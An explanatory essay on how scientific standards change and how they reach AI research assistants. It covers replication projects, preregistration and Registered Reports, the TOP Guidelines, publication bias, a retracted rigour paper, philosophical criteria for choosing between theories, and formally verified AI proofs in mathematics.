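### A hundred repeated studies

The reform movement grew out of several embarrassments in the early 2010s, which *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* describes. The psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people could sense future events. Other teams could not replicate them, and many psychologists began to worry that ordinary methods gave researchers too much freedom to find an effect. Around the same time, Diederik Stapel, a prominent social psychologist, admitted to fabricating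 data.

Nobody knew how many ordinary findings would replicate. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Its 270 contributors usually took the last experiment in an article and picked one key result before collecting data. They asked the original researchers for materials and comments on the plan, registered the plan publicly, and reported the result whatever it was.

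Of the 100 original results, 97 were significant. Only 35 of those 97 (36%) were significant again in the replications. If all the effects were real and as large as first reported, about 89 should have been. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Half of the cognitive psychology findings held up, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did.

Some of the 64% of replications that failed probably tested real effects that were smaller than first reported, because a replication with the median sample of about 70 people had less than a 40% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. But the p-values of the failed replications were spread almost as evenly as they would be if there were no effects at all, which suggests that many of the effects were close to zero.

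*A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* describes another defence. The American Psychological Association and several editorials suggested that "hidden moderators", unnoticed differences between the original study and the repeat, had made the replications ineffective. That could be true of any single study, but it doesn't easily explain why findings with stronger original evidence replicated more often, while the replicating team's experience made little difference.

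A larger project has since found much the same. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested findings from 164 papers in 54 journals, and 49% of the papers replicated by the usual test of significance. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Across 13 definitions of success, the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The papers dated from 2009 to 2018, when the reforms were new or still spreading, so these figures are a poor test of whether the reforms work.

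The replication rate was 55% when counted by individual claims rather than by papers. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call a rate low without saying what rate would be acceptable. The objection is fair, because a field that tests bold ideas should expect many of them to fail. But the original papers presented these findings as successes, and readers couldn't tell which ones to believe.

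### Sixteen analyses of one experiment

Suppose the writing exercise does nothing for anxiety. The psychologist has measured anxiety with two questionnaires, once on the day and once a week later. She can keep or drop the participants who wrote only a few lines, and she can adjust for how anxious people were at the start or leave that out. All of these choices are defensible, and together they give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 analyses. If the 16 were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be

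1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%.

They all use the same people, so their results overlap and the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

This can happen even if she is honest and doesn't run all 16. She might notice in the data that the people who wrote only a few lines look odd, drop them, and run a single test. With different data, she would have made a different choice that seemed just as sensible. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths".

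Preregistration removes the problem by having the researcher record her hypothesis and analysis plan in a public, date-stamped register before she collects data. She can still run the other 15 analyses, but readers can see which one she chose in advance and treat the rest as exploration.

Preregistration works only if the plan is specific and somebody compares it with the paper. A plan to "compare anxiety between the groups" still allows all 16 analyses. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) cites earlier research that found little evidence that preregistration works without a clear analysis plan.

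A Registered Report also changes when peer review happens. The psychologist submits her question, methods and analysis plan to a journal before she starts. Reviewers can object to a sample of only 20 people per group while the mistake is still easy to fix, and they can judge her reasons for choosing a particular alpha before anyone knows which choice would suit her results. If the journal accepts the plan, it agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the results. Reviewers read the paper again after the experiment, mainly to check that she followed the plan.

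Briggs and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens in which 96% of the results in ordinary psychology articles were significant, compared with 44% in Registered Reports. Part of the gap may come from researchers choosing Registered Reports when they doubt a finding, since the format guarantees publication even if the finding fails. But 96% was never a believable success rate, because even if every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, studies with 80% power would find a significant result only 80% of the time.

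### Rules for showing one's work

Readers can check a study only if they can see the plan, the data and the code. The best-known rules for sharing these are the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) Guidelines. The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, helped publish the first version in 2015, and more than 5,000 journals and organisations have signed up in support.

Grant, Corker and colleagues (2026), in *TOP 2025*, explain the current version. It covers seven practices: registering the study, sharing the protocol, sharing the analysis plan, following a reporting guideline, and sharing materials, data and code. A journal can set each requirement at one of three strengths. For an analysis plan, they are:

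- *Disclosed*: the researchers state whether a plan is available, and if so where and when they shared it.
- *Shared and cited*: they publish the plan and cite it in the paper.
- *Certified*: someone independent confirms that they shared it at the right time and that it was complete.

The guidelines also describe two checks for outsiders to perform. One is to rerun the code on the data to see whether it reproduces the published numbers. The other is to compare the paper with the earlier plans to make sure the researchers didn't omit results because of what they showed.

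The new version no longer uses the word "preregistration". According to *Consistent and precise description of research outputs could improve implementation*, researchers had been using the term for different documents created at different times, sometimes without registering the study. They now have to say which document they shared and when, for example "analysis plan, before data collection".

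The TOP Guidelines have a procedure for changing them, unlike the scientific constitution proposed by Thais and colleagues. An advisory board met twice a year from 2022 to 2024, reviewed the evidence on how journals had used the old version, and posted a draft for public comment before approving the new one. Changes take time to reach journals, though. The management journal OBHDP adopted "Level 2" of the guidelines in January 2025, and that same year the new version dropped numbered levels because they had made stricter rules look better for every kind of study. If someone asks an assistant what the guidelines require, it could find both the old and new terms in use.

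### What happens when other people redo the analysis

Data-sharing rules have changed what researchers do, at least where journals enforce them. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. The proportion of papers that came with a folder of this material rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% by 2021–2023. Some journals appointed a data editor to enforce the policy and rerun the code, and much of their improvement came within a year of the appointment.

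The team then reran the analyses in 110 articles from 2022 and 2023 and got the published results 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, data or code was missing, or the code failed or gave different numbers. The team also tried reasonable alternatives to the original analyses, such as adding a control variable or leaving out extreme cases. Of the estimates that had been significant, 72% stayed significant in the same direction, but only 45% did when the team measured the outcome in a different way.

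Brodeur and colleagues warn that this picture is probably optimistic, because they chose journals with strict policies and articles with accessible data. Teams with more coding experience also found more fragile results, so the 72% might have been lower if every team had been as experienced. The original test statistics clustered just on the significant side of the threshold, while those from the reanalyses did not, which is hard to explain without selective reporting. The data-sharing rules had not prevented this, though the shared data made it possible to detect.

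The Multi100 project, described in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026), gave analysts more freedom. It sampled 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, took one claim from each, and had at least five people independently analyse the original data for each. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) later had AI models reanalyse some of the same studies. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, their paper on that work, puts the number of human analysts in Multi100 at 507.

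Seventy-four percent of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. The size of the effect was much less stable, with only 34% of the reanalyses coming within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate and 57% within 0.20. For the psychologist expecting an effect of half a standard deviation, a difference of 0.20 could decide whether the exercise is worth recommending.

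These results show a limit of preregistration. Fixing the plan in advance stops the psychologist from choosing the analysis that favors her hypothesis, but she still doesn't know whether another sensible plan would have given a different answer. To find out, she could do a multiverse analysis, running all 16 versions and reporting the whole range of results. The new TOP Guidelines list multiverse and many-analyst studies alongside replications and Registered Reports as ways to verify a claim. According to Grant and colleagues, the first multiverse study tested whether women's fertility affects their religious and political attitudes, and the conclusions varied substantially with choices as minor as whom to exclude.

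### Where are the null results?

Political scientists are still far from judging studies by their procedure alone, which would make a well-run study that found nothing as publishable as one that found something. Briggs and colleagues used language models, checked against expert coders, to classify the findings in about 100,000 articles published in 156 political science journals between 2010 and 2024. Among articles that used statistics, over 90% highlighted a significant result in the abstract, and fewer than 2% reported only null results.

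We can roughly estimate how strongly publication favors significant results. The abstracts contain at least 45 significant findings for every null-only one. Suppose, generously, that every hypothesis political scientists test is true and every study has 80% power. They would then get four significant results for every null, so a significant result would have to be about 11 times as likely as a null to be published. If only half the hypotheses are true, the figure rises to about 60. Briggs and colleagues got a similar range, 10 to 100 times, from a more careful model.

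A paper that tests several hypotheses is less likely to have only null results. But if half the hypotheses are true and each paper tests three unrelated ones with 80% power, 19% of papers should still have only null results, nearly ten times the share that Briggs and colleagues found.

The pattern barely changed over the 15 years. Preregistered studies and experiments reported somewhat more null results, but the difference was small compared with the overall selection against null results. Editors are only partly to blame. Earlier studies reviewed by Briggs and colleagues found that researchers often don't write up null results, and that manuscripts submitted to one journal already showed signs of p-hacking, which peer review did little to change. Registered Reports have an advantage here because the journal agrees to publish before the results are known, so researchers have less reason to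 abandon a study that finds nothing.

In political science, the stated standard and common practice differ widely. An assistant might receive a guideline that a null result from a sound study is worth publishing, while almost every abstract in its training data reports a success.

### A retracted paper about rigour

In November 2023, a study seemed to provide direct evidence that the reforms make findings more reliable. John Protzko and his co-authors reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and replicated them, using large samples, preregistration and open methods. They found the expected effect in 86% of replication attempts. When one laboratory repeated another's finding, the effect was on average 97% as large. One of the researchers called it "an existence proof" in an announcement from UC Santa Barbara. Brian Nosek, the executive director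 of the Center for Open Science, was a co-author, and the center presented the study as a proof of concept in *the reforms are working*.

Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, compared the paper with the team's own records. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they pointed out that the project originally set out to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists study them (the decline effect), not to measure replicability. The team had also not preregistered the analyses behind its main claim, although it said in the paper that it had.

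The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the retraction notice, whose reasons include "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data", the practice preregistration is meant to prevent.

Protzko and his co-authors wrote that they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors" (Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*). Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who had reviewed their paper for the journal's investigation, wrote in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that she could find only a handful of the preregistrations the team said it had made for its pilot studies. She also noted that two peer reviewers had raised the missing detail about the pilots before publication. She came to doubt the reform movement as well as the paper, and warned readers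 not to trust anyone who promises solid science from "a few simple rituals".

Gelman, replying to Hullman, pointed out that the same faults are common in published research that nobody retracts, though he did not defend the paper. He also thinks preregistration can improve science that is already good, but not fix bad science.

The journal retracted the paper because of how the team had reached and described its conclusion, regardless of whether the 16 effects were real. The reformers' best evidence had therefore failed their own standard. Without the registered plans, critics could not have discovered that the team had changed its question, so in that respect the standard worked as intended. With the paper retracted, the case that the reforms raise replication rates rests on indirect evidence, such as the larger samples and stronger p-values that Bogdan found in psychology.

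### Do the reforms suit everyone?

An anthropologist who spends a year in a village can't write down her hypotheses before she knows what the villagers argue about. She may also be unable to publish her field notes without exposing the people in them. A theorist may have no data to share. A reviewer, human or AI, who marks down their work for having no registration is applying a rule made for experiments to a different kind of work.

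Grant and colleagues largely accept this criticism. They acknowledge that the original guidelines came mainly from social and behavioural scientists worried about significance testing and selective reporting, and that some of the rules fit other methods poorly. They argue that experts in each discipline should decide which rules apply, and that a journal may conclude that none do. This is sensible, but people tend to turn flexible guidance into a score. The Center for Open Science did so itself in 2020, when it began rating journals by adding up points across all the standards, though it has since discontinued the ratings.

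Experimenters doubt the reforms for a different reason. In *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research*, Gelman (2023) considers better measurement more important than preregistration and large samples. If the psychologist's questionnaire measures anxiety badly, a preregistered study of 500 people will measure it badly too. Grant and colleagues agree that weak research can be perfectly transparent, and that standards tempt people to comply for show. Psychologists turned significance testing into what Gigerenzer calls the null ritual, and they could turn preregistration into a ritual too. Open data can also cause problems, and Grant and colleagues mention early evidence of people using AI to produce large numbers of papers from public datasets.

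Other critics object that a small group of reformers has gained too much power over everyone's methods. The same few names do recur. Nosek was the corresponding author for the 2015 replication project, co-wrote both the TOP Guidelines and the retracted paper, and headed the organisation that maintains the guidelines. The advisory board has some protection against this, because at most five of the Center's staff and appointees can sit on it through their position, and they have no vote. During the update, its members had backgrounds in the social, behavioural and biomedical sciences, information science, ecology and the study of research itself.

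## Do the criteria for accepting theories and proofs change too?

The criteria for accepting theories and proofs change too, though usually more slowly than significance thresholds, and they are more closely tied to a field's aims. Two psychologists can agree that a result is sound and still disagree about which theory explains it, and a p-value can't settle that dispute. Scientists compare theories by how well each one fits the evidence, how simple it is and what else it explains, but those who share these criteria often apply them differently. Mathematicians ask whether a proof is correct, and often whether it helps them see why the theorem is true.

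### Five criteria and two systems of planets

In 1977 the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, named five things that scientists want from a theory:

- *Accuracy*: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- *Consistency*: it doesn't contradict itself or the accepted theories in neighbouring fields.
- *Scope*: it explains more than the observations it was designed for.
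- *Simplicity*: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected.
- *Fruitfulness*: it leads researchers to new phenomena, or to connections they had missed.

Kuhn was answering critics who accused him of reducing the choice between theories to "mob psychology". He agreed that scientists have good reasons for their choices, and that these five are among the main ones. But he didn't think the reasons were enough to dictate a choice, and his best example is the contest between Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred one.

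Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was also more consistent with the physics of the time, which used a stationary central earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on what one meant by simplicity. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in either. But Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of the planets' movements, including their occasional backward motion, while Ptolemy needed two. Kepler and Galileo cared a great deal about that difference, though an astronomer who mainly calculated positions had less reason to.

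Even accuracy can favor either of two rival theories, depending on which facts are compared. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Their rivals, who believed in oxygen, could explain the changes in weight when things burn. A chemist had to decide which of these facts mattered more, and Kuhn saw nothing unscientific in either choice.

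Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values that influence a choice, not as rules that determine it. Scientists who share them can still disagree, just as two people who both value honesty and kindness can disagree about what to tell a sick friend. He also thought this disagreement was useful. If every astronomer in 1600 had followed a rule that favored Ptolemy's system, nobody would have done the work that made the Copernican system accurate.

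### When invisible things became respectable

Kuhn thought the list itself was fairly permanent, as long as nobody defined the criteria too precisely. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in his 1984 book *Science and Values* that the aims of science change too, and that scientists can change them for good reasons.

In the eighteenth century, most natural philosophers held that science should draw general laws from observation and avoid speculating about hidden causes. Iranzo (1995), in *Epistemic Values in Science*, recounts how three men broke this rule. David Hartley explained sensation by the vibration of tiny particles in the nerves, Georges-Louis Le Sage explained gravity by streams of invisible particles, and Roger Boscovich built matter out of points of force. Critics objected to this kind of theory, whatever its merits. The three kept their theories and defended a different method,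 in which a scientist may propose a hidden cause, work out what we should observe if it exists, and then check.

Theories of this kind later had some striking successes. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a theory of light as waves in an invisible medium, the ether, for a prize in Paris. Siméon Poisson, a judge who disliked the theory, calculated that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot. By about 1840 the philosophers of science John Herschel and William Whewell had firmly supported hypotheses about unobservable things. According to Laudan, they pointed out that the official rule no longer matched the theories scientists preferred.

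A community can be right to change its standards even if the theory that prompted the change doesn't survive. Fresnel's ether and Le Sage's particles don't exist, so the theories that helped overturn the old standard were partly wrong. But physicists and biologists have relied on the new standard ever since, for atoms and genes among other things.

Laudan argued that scientists can use facts, methods and aims to argue about one another. Philosophers had traditionally thought that scientists settled disagreements about facts by appealing to shared methods, and disagreements about methods by appealing to shared aims, but had no way to settle disagreements about aims. Laudan said an aim can be rejected if nobody has any idea how to achieve it, as with infallible knowledge, or if the field's best theories don't fit it, as with the ban on unobservables. The followers of Descartes are another example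 of the second case. They rejected Newton's gravity because action at a distance was unintelligible, but by the 1740s they couldn't show that one body pushing another was any more intelligible. It then made sense to stop demanding that kind of intelligibility.

Laudan argued that standards can change rationally because scientists rarely replace their theories, methods and aims all at once. If they did, defending the new package by its own standards would be circular, and the package would fail the old ones. Fresnel's supporters and opponents disagreed about hidden causes, but they agreed that a theory has to match what people observe, so both sides accepted the bright spot as evidence. Geneticists similarly kept the 5% chance of a false alarm when they changed the threshold that achieves it.

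The reply has limits. Iranzo objects that Laudan's test of fit is too weak, since a clash between a field's aims and its theories shows that something is wrong but not which of them to change. In 1750 a critic could have used the same clash as a reason to drop Hartley's theory. Lugg (1986), in *An Alternative to the Traditional Model?*, argues that scientists rarely settle disagreements about facts by appealing to methods, or disagreements about methods by appealing to aims. He thinks they mostly argue, attack weak points, borrow from their opponents and gradually come closer together, and that no general theory of rationality will capture this. *The Laws of Scientific Change*, a textbook chapter, sets out a related argument from past failure: historians and philosophers have never accepted any of the general theories of scientific change proposed so far.

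These objections count against Laudan's model as a procedure someone could follow. They don't show that the changes were irrational, because people can have good reasons for a decision without having a formula for it. But they are a problem for anyone who hopes to program such a formula into an assistant.

### A different list

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, asked whether Kuhn's criteria are really guides to the truth. She compared them with a list she had assembled from the work of feminist scientists and critics of science. Both lists include agreement with the evidence. The rest of hers looks quite different:

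- *Novelty*: the theory departs from accepted ones.
- *Heterogeneity*: it allows for different kinds of things, without treating one kind as the standard and the others as defective versions of it.
- *Mutual interaction*: it looks for influence in both directions, instead of one active cause and one passive object.
- *Applicability to human needs*: the research can help reduce hunger or illness, for example.
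- *Diffusion of power*: people can use the research and take part in it without rare expertise or expensive equipment.

Biologists used to describe fertilisation as energetic sperm acting on a passive egg. Researchers who expected mutual interaction found that the egg contributes a good deal. Longino's fullest example comes from economics, where a common model treats each household as a single decision-maker, which is simpler than modelling a husband, a wife and children whose interests may conflict. But simplicity would be a reason to believe the model only if we had grounds for thinking that families are simple. The model also obscures who holds power in the household.

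Economists have since tested this. In the late 1970s the British government began paying child benefit to mothers, replacing an allowance that had mostly gone into fathers' pay packets. If a household were a single decision-maker, its spending shouldn't depend on who received the money. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's after the change. Economists could reject the simpler model because it was inaccurate, without adopting anything from Longino's list. But somebody first had to think the more complicated model was worth testing, and a strong preference for simplicity discourages that.

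One worry is that political aims could decide what people believe. Longino says that nobody may ignore the evidence for the sake of novelty, and that the last two items on the list matter more for choosing what to work on than for judging what is plausible. She argues that each community needs standards, that those standards are provisional, and that they should be subject to criticism, for which she sets out conditions. She doesn't argue that all feminists, let alone all scientists, should adopt the list.

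### Three theories and no good rule

Suppose a community has agreed on its criteria. It might still hope for a rule that combines them into an overall ranking. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, shows why this is harder than it looks, by treating each criterion like a voter in an election and each theory like a candidate. Take three theories, A, B and C:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
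|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

The natural rule of preferring whichever theory does better on most of the criteria doesn't always work. Suppose theory A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. Each theory then loses to one of the others, so the rule gives no ranking.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not specific to majority voting. Okasha adapts his four conditions to theories:

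- The rule gives an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria.
- If one theory does better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- No single criterion always decides.
- The order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, and not on how any third theory does.

No rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more theories, even though each condition sounds mild. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to combine the criteria and no neutral way to choose among them, whereas Arrow's theorem implies that there is no acceptable way to combine them.

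Scientists do manage to choose theories, so some assumption in the argument that they can't must be wrong. Majority voting works well when there are only two theories, but climate scientists compare many models, and even a simple correlation between x and y has at least three possible explanations: x may cause y, y may cause x, or something else may cause both.

Another solution, letting accuracy decide and using the other criteria only to break ties, works poorly because real data contain errors. A curve with enough bends will pass through every point on a graph, including the mistaken ones, and then predict new points badly. So statisticians deliberately give up some fit for simplicity.

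The philosopher Michael Morreau objects to the demand that the rule handle every possible set of rankings. *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (Okasha, 2015) explains his point that new data could change which of two theories is more accurate, but nothing could change which is simpler, so many combinations of rankings can never occur. This may well remove the problem for a single choice between known theories, but it helps less with a general-purpose rule. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) argues that scientists want one rule they can use for different theories and criteria. Anyone writing software would want the same.

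The most promising solution is to give the rule more information. A ranking shows that one theory is more accurate than another but not by how much. A Bayesian starts with a probability for each theory and multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that theory is true. A theory that starts at 0.2 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.3 scores 0.06, while one that starts at 0.1 and gives it a probability of 0.9 scores 0.09, so the second ranks higher. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because these numbers contain more information than a ranking. Okasha accepts that such numbers aren't always available, and it is hard to imagine measuring fruitfulness this way.

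Grades need less precision than numbers. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* takes this route, and so does Boyer-Kassem, who suggests how an astronomer around 1600 might have marked the two systems:

| System | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very good |

His preferred rule compares the theories' middle grades, which are both "Good". It breaks the tie in favour of the theory whose grades lie closer together, which is Ptolemy's. If the astronomer counts simplicity twice, Copernicus's theory wins instead.

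Boyer-Kassem proves that, with grades, infinitely many rules meet his versions of Arrow's conditions. He narrows them to one by also requiring a limit on how much a mistaken grade can affect the result. But someone still has to choose the weights, which is what the astronomers disagreed about, so this solution to Arrow's problem still leaves Kuhn's.

### Can a theory earn trust without a test?

Physicists are having this kind of argument now. String theorists propose that the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings, which would bring gravity and quantum physics into one theory. Seeing the strings directly would take energies far beyond those of any existing accelerator. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid argued that physicists can still have reasons to trust the theory. His reasons were that they have searched hard for alternatives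 and found none, that the theory explains things it wasn't designed to explain, and that earlier theories with these merits turned out to be right. For instance, physicists were confident about the Higgs boson for decades before they detected it in 2012.

The physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk replied in *Nature* with *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014). They asked what evidence would persuade a string theorist to give up the theory. If none would, they said, the theory isn't science, however elegant it is. They also feared that loosening the standard would damage public trust in science.

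Dawid has a point about the missing alternatives, because if able people search for a rival theory for forty years and fail, that is some evidence that few rivals exist. How strong that evidence is depends on how many theories are possible and how well people have searched, and nobody knows either. The comparison with the Higgs boson is also too favorable to string theory, because the Higgs belonged to a theory that had already passed many experimental tests. Scientists dropped the ban on unobservables after successes like Arago's bright spot, and string theorists have nothing like that yet.

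Some of the disagreement may be about what the criteria are for. *The dialogue between Feyerabend and Laudan* (Salimena, 2022) reinterprets Dawid's ideas in terms of pursuit, meaning the decision to work on a theory. Dawid's arguments are good reasons for a physicist to spend a career on string theory and for a funder to pay her, but much weaker reasons to believe that strings exist. Dawid wants them to count towards belief as well, so the distinction doesn't end the dispute, but an assistant that ignored it would often confuse whether a theory is worth working on with whether it is true.

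### A proof nobody could read

Mathematicians have also had to decide what to accept, though their task seems easier because a proof is either valid or not. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. An earlier proof, from 1879, had been accepted for eleven years before someone found the mistake.

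Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that any such map must contain at least one. A computer then checked, for each arrangement, that one could shrink that part of the map, colour the smaller map with four colours and extend the colouring to the original. The smallest map would therefore need only four colours, which contradicts the assumption, so no map needs five. The checking took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and no human could repeat it by hand.

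Many mathematicians were unhappy with the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting it changed the meaning of "proof" to include something like an experiment. Others suspected a bug. Georges Gonthier removed most of that suspicion in 2005 by verifying the whole argument, including the computer's part, with a proof checker.

The mathematician William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. People wanted to understand why it was true, and a list of cases didn't explain that. Mathematicians now generally accept the theorem and accept computation as part of a proof, but many would still welcome a proof that gives more understanding.

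### What a proof checker certifies

AI systems have made the issue much more pressing. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Later that month the company published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Both proofs came with versions written in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs.

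To use Lean, a mathematician writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps before it. The author's fame and the persuasiveness of the prose don't affect the result. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a fault, and the kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely for faults.

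Proof-checking software can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, 1 divided by 0 equals 0, because division has to give an answer for every pair of numbers. Someone who forgets this could prove a statement slightly different from the one they intended. So a person still has to read the statement and its definitions, but that is far less work than reading the whole proof.

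Formalising proofs has also become faster. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof about the densest way to stack spheres. The referees reported that they were 99% certain of it but couldn't check everything. He and his colleagues then took until 2014 to verify it with proof checkers. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October and formalised it in Lean the next day, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

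Mathematicians can now be certain of a theorem before anyone understands it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that certainty isn't enough, even if AI outperforms people at every core task of science. They want human communities to be able to explain and challenge results, and to keep the skills to do so. Otherwise people couldn't notice or fix mistakes in new situations. They suggest recording some findings as verified but not yet understood, and making it a priority to explain them.

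They admit that explaining a result that already works takes time away from finding new ones. They would let doctors use a drug before it is explained, because patients could die waiting, as doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding them. In pure mathematics, though, understanding is much of what people want. An AI proof can also be understandable. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, which other mathematicians can study and reuse.

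The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared four months before these two proofs. A working group of 16 people wrote it after a conference in Leiden, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It describes proof as giving both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why a conclusion is true. It warns that AI can produce wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct ones, and that errors can arise when people translate between ordinary and formal mathematics.

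The authors ask mathematical organisations to hold automated results to standards that address these risks. Their suggestions include a human description of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, and outside review before submission. Human authors would remain responsible for correctness. Results would still have to appear in peer-reviewed publications, because a press release or blog post can't replace the community's scrutiny.

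OpenAI announced its proofs itself, which is the kind of publicity the declaration cautions against. But the Lean versions offer more assurance of correctness than a referee usually can. Referees of a paper with Lean-checked proofs could spend most of their time on the theorem's statement, the ideas and the credit due to earlier work. The declaration's demand for a human explanation may then matter more than its demand for verification.

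### One fixed weighting

Suppose a developer gives an assistant Kuhn's five criteria and a permanent weight for each. Users would get consistent answers and could see how the assistant reached them, and nobody could persuade it to give simplicity more weight just to favour a theory they liked. If one theory did better on every criterion, the weights wouldn't matter.

The weights given to these criteria matter when scientists disagree. In Boyer-Kassem's example, the verdict on Copernicus depends on whether simplicity counts once or twice, and an astronomer in 1600 had no observation to show which was right. A developer who built either weighting into an assistant would decide the question for every user, possibly without noticing it.

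Adjusting the weights later wouldn't cover every kind of change. Hartley and Le Sage wanted scientists to consider a kind of hypothesis that the old rules excluded, and changing the weight on simplicity or scope would not have made it acceptable. In mathematics, one criterion split into two. Before 1976, the same proof could usually provide both certainty and understanding, so a designer would have had little reason to score the two separately.

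An assistant could avoid choosing a single ranking by reporting how each theory does on each criterion and which weights would reverse the order, much as a multiverse analysis reports the results of all 16 analyses. A physicist who asked about string theory would then learn that it does well on scope and badly on experimental support, and that her colleagues disagree about how much the weak support should count against the scope.

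## Which standards do current AI research assistants follow, and where do they get them?

Developers deliberately choose only a few of the scientific standards an AI research assistant follows. When the psychologist asks how many people to recruit for her writing-exercise study, the assistant's answer depends partly on papers going back decades, partly on what raters liked when the developer last trained the model, and partly on what she just typed. These influences can conflict, and they go out of date at different speeds.

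| Where a standard comes from | Whose standard it is, and from when | What updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Common practice over many decades, up to the training cutoff | Training on newer text |
| Raters' judgements | What the raters thought good when the developer asked them | New ratings and more training |
| Reward models built on reviews or citations | The taste of past reviewers and readers | Retraining on newer reviews or citations |
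| Benchmarks | The published result or answer key at the time someone built the test | A new version of the test |
| Software defaults | The choice of the package's programmers, sometimes decades ago | A new release, or a user who changes the setting |
| Retrieved documents | Whatever the document's date is | Each new search |
| The user's instructions | The user's own standard, today | Each new message |

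### How much of the literature follows a new rule?

Pretraining text is the slowest of these to change. Suppose the number of papers published each year doubles every 15 years and has done so for a long time. The share of all papers that are under ten years old is then

1 − 1/2^(10/15) ≈ 37%.

If a fifth of recent papers follow a new rule, such as justifying the sample size, and no older papers do, the rule appears in about 7% of the corpus. Even if every researcher had adopted it overnight, the papers that follow it would take 15 years to make up half of the corpus.

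Many of the other standards come from habit. *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context* (2026) notes that researchers commonly stick to the 5% significance threshold and 80% power even when those numbers conflict with the scientific question.

Some new papers also reach the training data more easily than others. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the servers where researchers post papers before peer review. One of them, arXiv, holds mostly computing and mathematics papers and lets people download them in bulk. The main servers for biology and medicine restrict automated copying, so the best-known open training datasets largely leave out their papers. A reform in biology may therefore take longer to reach a model than a reform in machine learning.

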